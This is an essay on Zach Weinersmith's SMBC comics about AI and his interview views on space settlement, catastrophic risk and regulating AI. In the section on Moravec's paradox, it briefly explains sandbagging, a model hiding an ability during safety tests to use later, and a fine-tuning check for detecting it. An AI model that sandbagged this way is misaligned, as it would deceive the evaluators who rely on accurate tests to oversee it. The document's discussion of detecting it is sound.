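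Liberman's *PhD-level intelligence?* (May 2026) takes its heading from another sales phrase and includes a strip by Weinersmith. In the hovertext, Weinersmith suspects that people in the field have been making the same joke, word for word, for 20 years. A reader searched digitized magazines and found what looked like a 1994 advertisement promising "PhD-level intelligence" in a tool for finding software bugs. Other readers were reminded of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer takes control of the world, and of a humorous article crediting ChatGPT with both the intelligence and the poor personal choices of a PhD.

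### Pretending to be bad at housework

The character in "Brains vs. Supercomputers" who defended the brain by judging pictures was relying on Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to make a computer play board games like an adult but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing the difficulty, while arithmetic is recent and people are bad at it.

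An SMBC strip of 12 June 2026 gives a different explanation for AI's trouble with chores. According to a reader of Language Log's *More on Moravec's Paradox* (2026), the machines are like lazy husbands who pretend to be bad at them so that their wives will stop asking. The woman in the strip sees through this at once because she has seen men do it so often. In the hovertext, the speaker now finds videos of AI failing to fold laundry hilarious.

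Several readers had their own versions. One had shared a college apartment with someone who claimed not to know how to wash dishes. Another recalled Descartes' monkeys, which could talk but chose not to. A third suggested that the models consider care work beneath them because they learned from the writings of intellectuals. A fourth wrote, "Come on, AI, when you wanted to you solved protein folding".

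AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and they worry about it because a model that hides an ability during safety tests could use it later. Poor results alone don't show whether a model is sandbagging, so one check is to give it a little training on the task. A model that lacks the skill should improve slowly, while one that is sandbagging may improve suddenly after a few examples. Laundry robots are much more likely to simply lack the skill, since cloth is floppy and lands differently each time.

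The blog post *the jig is up* (2026) also connected the strip with the AI effect, people's habit of deciding that a task never required real intelligence once a computer can do it. Its example is chess. A GoComics reader of "Brains vs. Supercomputers" had set the bar at understanding a poem or inventing a joke that takes lateral thinking. Chatbots now do both well enough for people to argue about the quality, and people tend to move the bar at around that point.

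### August to October 2026

At least seven strips carried the tag "ai" between 28 August and 18 October 2026, a period in which a daily comic publishes 52. The tagged strips vary widely, and the hovertext of at least two doesn't mention AI. In the hovertext of Weinersmith's *Break* (2026), the speaker wants the last panel on his tombstone, and in that of *Reactions* (2026), engineers set themselves on fire to see what happens.

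Money comes up in the hovertext of two strips. In the hovertext of *Gates* (2026), Weinersmith wonders whether the cost of chips has reduced conspiracies. The title probably refers to the conspiracy theory that Bill Gates was putting microchips in vaccines, which would be expensive now that AI companies are buying so many chips. The hovertext of *All Right* (2026) is about a man who has only a week to live but is at least drawing a salary.

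On 8 October, Weinersmith published a second strip called "Prompt". The speaker in its hovertext remembers believing in something wholeheartedly "back when I was in art school". Weinersmith studied English and then physics, so the speaker is again his comic persona.

The persona also likes to be on good terms with the future rulers. In the hovertext of "Wants" (2026), the speaker assures a robot overlord that they do "not have a fetish for robot overlords". The joke plays on a line from *The Simpsons*, in which a newsreader who thinks giant ants are about to conquer the Earth hastily welcomes them. In the hovertext of "Thought" (April 2020), the speaker predicts being "so well-positioned when the robot revolution comes", and the speaker in "Paradox" (September 2026) has supposedly been on the machines' side for years.

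All three speakers expect machines to remember who supported them, which is also the assumption behind Roko's basilisk. Searches for a comic about the basilisk itself lead to Randall Munroe's xkcd 1450 rather than an SMBC strip. Explain xkcd's *1450* annotates Munroe's comic.

In the hovertext of *Experience* (28 August 2026), Weinersmith remarks that it has somehow become "Experience Machine month". The experience machine comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the same book as the utility monster. In the thought experiment, scientists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You can choose a lifetime of such experiences in advance, and once inside you won't know they aren't real. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done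 them.

The two thought experiments challenge different parts of utilitarianism. The monster is a problem for adding up happiness across people, whereas the machine is a problem even if there is only one person, because it suggests that happiness isn't all that person wants. An AI told to maximize felt happiness would have good reason to put people in tanks. It would have to leave most of them out if it respected their choices, but it would find no objections if it relied on what they said once inside.

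People might also refuse the machine only because they dislike giving up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the offer. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in such a machine, then asked whether they would want to leave it for reality. About half preferred to stay, which is hard to explain if contact with reality matters as much to people as Nozick thought.

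## What Weinersmith says in his own voice

Weinersmith has given his views on technology and human survival mainly in two books, *Soonish* and *A City on Mars*, and in interviews about them. AI is a side issue in most of this material. He and his wife Kelly spent years researching space settlement, but he answers questions about AI as an interested amateur.

### Soonish

*Soonish: Ten Emerging Technologies That'll Improve and/or Ruin Everything* (2017) covers cheap access to space, asteroid mining, fusion power, programmable matter, robotic construction, augmented reality, synthetic biology, precision medicine, printed organs and brain-computer interfaces. For each one, the Weinersmiths ask how far it has come, what stands in its way, what could go wrong and how it would change the world.

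AI isn't one of the ten technologies with a chapter in *Soonish*, though it would help with several of them. A robot that builds houses, for example, needs good software. A list of ten leaves out a great deal, so AI's absence tells us little about how important the Weinersmiths thought it was. They had plenty of other material. Their conversation with the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Kelly Weinersmith and Zach Weinersmith on Soonish* also covers the nasal cycle, in which people's nostrils take turns doing most of the breathing.

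In May 2024 Weinersmith looked back on the two space chapters in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He thought the Weinersmiths had been right that asteroid mining was almost certainly of no use to Earth, and said he had become more cynical about it since. The chapter on reaching orbit was harder to finish because it covered reusable rockets as well as exotic ideas such as space elevators. Reusable rockets didn't exist when the couple began writing, but then SpaceX started landing them, and the couple had to keep updating the number of landings until the publisher took the manuscript.

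### How the Weinersmiths became "space bastards"

Those landings led to the next book. By Weinersmith's rough figures, the price of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $1 million in 1957 to $10,000 around 1970, stayed there or rose for more than four decades, then fell by another three-quarters after 2015. The Weinersmiths thought people might soon be living in space and decided to write about how to govern them, though their editor told them never to use the word "governance" in a popular book.

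Before they could write about laws for a settlement, they had to find out what living there would be like. About two years into research that took four or five, they began to doubt much of what enthusiasts said in public. The manuscript had become a collection of bad news without a thesis. Their editor insisted that they state one, and once they had decided on it, they cut about 30 percent of the text. By then they called themselves "space bastards". Weinersmith has met people with the same opinions who prefer "space humanists", but he thinks "bastard" is more appropriate.

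One of the first facts to change their minds was that the Moon has very little carbon. People are about 20 percent carbon, and Weinersmith guesses that an apple tree might contain a quarter or half a tonne. Anyone who wants an apple tree on the Moon has to ship in that carbon.

Children were a bigger problem, because a settlement has to raise its own people, while a research base can send for replacements. Nobody has spent more than 437 days in space at a stretch, and astronauts' hip bones lose roughly 1 percent of their density each month even with hard exercise. Those figures come from space stations, where people float. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity and Mars about two-fifths, which may be enough to prevent the damage, but nobody knows. Weinersmith is happy for an informed adult to sign a waiver and go, but he objects to having babies there because a baby can't consent to the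 experiment.

Weinersmith doesn't think the billionaires who promote space settlement are insincere. He shares Silicon Valley's belief in progress, but thinks its enthusiasts often neglect history and social science. The Mars Society, which campaigns for settlement, once collected proposals for Martian cities, and he noticed that several would put public services on a blockchain without explaining how the city government would work. EconTalk's *Space Age Utopianism* lists "the danger of all-encompassing utopianism" among the subjects of a later conversation with Roberts.

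### Mars as a backup

Many advocates of space settlement argue that a second home would save humanity if something destroyed Earth. When Rodriguez asked about this in the interview, Weinersmith imagined somebody dividing up a budget to get humanity through the next century, and said the share for space settlement would be "probably zero".

His main reason is how large the settlement would have to be. A colony that needs supplies from Earth would die soon after Earth did, so a backup has to make everything it needs. He thinks this would take about a million people, and perhaps many times more. Making advanced microchips, for example, takes a global economy of billions of people and a lot of water. Because chips are so light, one rocket could carry an enormous number of them, and a Martian company would have no commercial reason to make its own. The settlers would save money by importing chips,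 but would then have no chip industry if Earth died.

In the early 1990s, eight people lived for two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse of 3.14 acres in Arizona. They spent most of their time growing food but still lost between 10 and 18 percent of their weight, and at one point they needed oxygen from outside. At the same area per head, a million people would need a greenhouse of about 1,600 square kilometres, roughly twice the size of Singapore. Weinersmith admits that the real figure could be higher or lower, because researchers have run so few such experiments. He also thinks that Biosphere 2 basically worked and that people are too hard on it.

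Even a badly damaged Earth would be a better place to live than Mars, because it would still have air, water, normal gravity and shielding from radiation. To help a small group survive, Weinersmith recommends digging a hole or building a city under the sea. In Mindscape's *Kelly and Zach Weinersmith on Building Cities on the Moon and Mars* (2023), he told the physicist Sean Carroll that he had once tried to work out what would make Earth as bad as Mars, and could only think of hitting it with a lot of very large asteroids.

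He told Carroll that he and Kelly basically accept the backup argument over the long term, but that for at least the next century a dollar is almost certainly better spent on reducing some other catastrophic risk. He referred to the philosopher Toby Ord's list of dangers. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years: about 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values. On those numbers, a perfect refuge from asteroids would do no more good than cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by 0.003 percent of its present size.

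Weinersmith mentioned Ord's list to make a point about priorities and didn't give any of its numbers. He evidently knows the literature that ranks AI as the largest danger, but citing the list doesn't mean he accepts Ord's estimate for AI.

### Could settlement make things worse?

Weinersmith also suspects that settling space could increase the risk of extinction. His first worry is the energy of heavy objects moving at high speed. Something moving at 3 kilometres per second hits with about as much energy as its own weight in TNT. Objects in low orbit travel at nearly 8 kilometres per second, and because energy grows with the square of speed, they have as much energy as about seven times their weight in TNT. The International Space Station weighs around 420 tonnes, so its energy of motion equals about 3,000 tonnes of TNT, or a fifth of the Hiroshima bomb. It would break up in the atmosphere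 and do far less damage than that on the ground, but Weinersmith is thinking of a future in which many countries, companies and rich individuals each control millions of tonnes.

Asteroids raise a similar problem. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney added that impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen only every 50 to 100 million years, a chance of between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in a million per century. If the chance of somebody misusing the power to move asteroids is higher than that, the defence adds more risk than it removes. Weinersmith doesn't claim to know which chance is higher, and would like some regulation in the meantime.

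His third worry is war between planets. Armies have held back from using gas and germs partly because the wind can change and diseases can spread back to the side that released them. Someone on Mars who attacked Earth would have much less to fear because the journey between the planets takes six months. He calls this speculative and doesn't expect such a war soon, since an early Martian colony would be easy to destroy.

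### The cathedral of survival

The Weinersmiths call two arguments for space settlement superficially plausible. One is the "hot tub argument", which says that a person who moves to Mars, like a person who buys a hot tub, shouldn't have to prove that it will benefit humanity. They reply that a hot tub doesn't create tension between nuclear powers, whereas a scramble for the few good sites on the Moon might.

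The other is the "cathedral of survival", the argument that humanity would be safer in the very long run with a second population somewhere else. The work may take longer than a lifetime, but so did many medieval cathedrals, and somebody still had to start them. Rodriguez suggested a more cheerful version, in which settlement is good because more people would live good lives. Weinersmith found that compelling too, but asked whether settling soon was the best way to achieve it.

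Advocates have a partial answer to his population figure. Casey Handmer, a physicist who favours settling Mars, estimated in about 2018 that 100,000 people could keep a settlement going by themselves if AI and robotics advanced enormously. That is a tenth of Weinersmith's figure and the lowest estimate the Weinersmiths found, but it is still far more people than anyone has a plan to send.

Advocates can also challenge the comparison with bunkers. People in a bunker share a planet with whatever drove them underground. An engineered disease might persist on the surface for decades, or a hostile government might search for survivors. Mars would be much safer from both. Weinersmith's own argument about war depends on Mars's distance from Earth, because the six-month trip that protects a Martian attacker from germs would also protect a Martian settler from a plague on Earth.

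This is a good reason to want a self-sufficient settlement eventually. It does little to address risks in the next few decades, when a Martian colony would still need deliveries from Earth. It also wouldn't apply to a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably build rockets to reach Mars.

Weinersmith accepts that work on space settlement could begin now, but he would start with biology. If he and Kelly had NASA's budget, they would breed animals in altered gravity, starting with simple ones, and build many sealed ecosystems to learn which mixtures of species last. They would later combine the two programmes on the Moon, from which people can get home in a couple of days. Meanwhile, lawyers and diplomats would work out who may use what. They call the plan "wait and go big". They want a large settlement because it would give people more than one employer to choose from, and on Mars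 an employer might also own the oxygen.

### What if AI does the research?

Rodriguez thought AI might change this timetable. If companies build systems that can do science as well as people can, she said, they could run millions of copies and assign some of them to work on space settlement. She conceded that children and trees would still take years to grow.

Weinersmith said he was excited about AI and agreed that if everything changed completely in 20 years, parts of the book would be wrong. He could imagine a computer designing a drug that stopped bone loss, but he found it hard to imagine that it would be ethical to give the drug to pregnant women just because it had appeared safe in a simulation. AI might also bring better rockets, but heavy objects would still be dangerous and would reach their targets sooner.

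On Handmer's robots, Weinersmith argued that if Mars becomes practical once everybody has the equivalent of 100 robot butlers, people will have the butlers on Earth too. Moving to Mars would then be "the aesthetic choice of an advanced humanity", as in *Star Trek*, and no longer a matter of tough pioneers or urgent escape. He said he would stay home in his orchard and have the robots feed him cupcakes. He added that anyone who likes that future should concentrate on making sure humanity survives long enough to reach it.

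This objection works well against the romance of the frontier, but less well against the argument that Mars would be insurance. Suppose a bunker costs $1 billion and a self-sufficient Mars settlement costs $10 trillion, and robots make both a hundred times cheaper. The bunker, at $10 million, is still the better bargain, but a rich country could now afford the $100 billion for Mars as well. Cheap robot labour could therefore make Mars worth having as a second refuge, even though the bunker would still come first.

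Weinersmith had already become less dismissive of such scenarios by the time he spoke to Carroll on Mindscape in November 2023. He said he had "kind of laughed" two years earlier at the estimate of 100,000 people because it assumed huge developments in AI and robotics, but "that's changed". He remained sceptical of other parts of the proposals, but wondered whether robots might be able to set everything up in advance within 20 years. He said that he and Kelly were uncomfortable making predictions because the decisive advance might come from somewhere surprising.

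In the same conversation, he had said that developments in space could be predicted at most about 50 years ahead. Six months later, he told 80,000 Hours that AI had become so weird that he couldn't predict even five years ahead, at least for language models.

Rodriguez tried once more, suggesting that a huge AI workforce might make raw materials the limiting factor and so make space worth mining. Weinersmith replied that economic growth measures value, which doesn't have to come from using more material. An iPhone is worth almost nothing if you melt it down. He cited a World Bank figure, which he got from the economist Charles Kenny, that natural resources make up about 2.5 percent of national wealth. Around 90 percent of that is fossil fuels, which space doesn't have, so only about 0.25 percent of national wealth is the kind of thing a space miner could replace.

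He added that if people wanted to talk about really strange futures, they could put everyone's brain into virtual reality and create unlimited value there. He said this "seems kind of sad", which is close to how Robert Nozick expected people to react to his experience machine.

### Rules for AI

Weinersmith suggested on Mindscape that an episode in the history of space law may be relevant to the debate about AI. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in space and frightened everybody, including themselves. The political scientist James Clay Moltz argues that this fear helped produce the treaties that followed.

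He was blunter with Rodriguez, saying that perhaps a robot would have to start killing people before anyone decided that "maybe there should be some rules". He also saw a danger in regulating before anyone knows what needs regulating, and guessed that the best time is somewhere in between. He and Kelly had found a similar argument in several books by scholars of space law, who wrote that acting early would probably save a lot of money and strife but that governments seldom do it.

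The comparison is encouraging only if people can recover from the first serious AI accident. The nuclear tests of 1962 knocked out satellites and street lights, but both governments could still negotiate afterward. People who fear superintelligence often doubt that the first failure would be so mild. Weinersmith didn't address that doubt in either interview. He also didn't estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or say whether he thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous by default.

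Weinersmith came closest to the subject when Rodriguez asked about sending digital minds into space. He said he hadn't thought about it much. He doubted that biological humans would ever reach other stars, unless they went as "pets of some future intelligence", and thought that machines might be the way to spread minds that far. He said he didn't know whether more minds would be a good thing. When Rodriguez worried about sending them out before anyone had thought about how to govern space, Weinersmith answered that perhaps they would be "nice space minds".

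### Work and roses

At the end of the interview, Rodriguez asked Weinersmith what he was most excited about seeing in his lifetime, and he chose faster productivity growth. Economists measure this as total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and equipment. He compared growth of 1.5 percent a year with 3 percent. Over 40 years, the first raises output by about 80 percent, while the second more than triples it.

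He had looked for signs that AI was already having this effect. Productivity was up, but in May 2024 he didn't think AI was the reason yet, though he said it might become one. AI systems have taken on much more work since then. He hoped for a period like the one his great-grandmother lived through. She was born on a farm in 1900 and lived to see electrification, aeroplanes and rockets.

Weinersmith had mixed feelings about AI taking over his work. As an artist, he found it "a little creepy" to watch AI get closer to doing his job, and he told listeners that the same would happen to them. He didn't complain about companies training image generators on artists' work, or argue that drawings by machines aren't art. He thought he might spend more time growing roses if AI put him out of a job. He wanted people to have more leisure and to use it to return to the physical world that smartphones had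 drawn them away from.

Rodriguez said she would make ceramics, and Weinersmith offered to put trees in her pots. He said the robots would do all the unpleasant work "until they kill us". This is hardly a forecast, since it came at the end of a joke about pottery. He was still publishing SMBC in October 2026, when he wrote in the hovertext of *Random* (2026) that persuading one teenage girl to use the word "epistemic" would make the whole career worthwhile.
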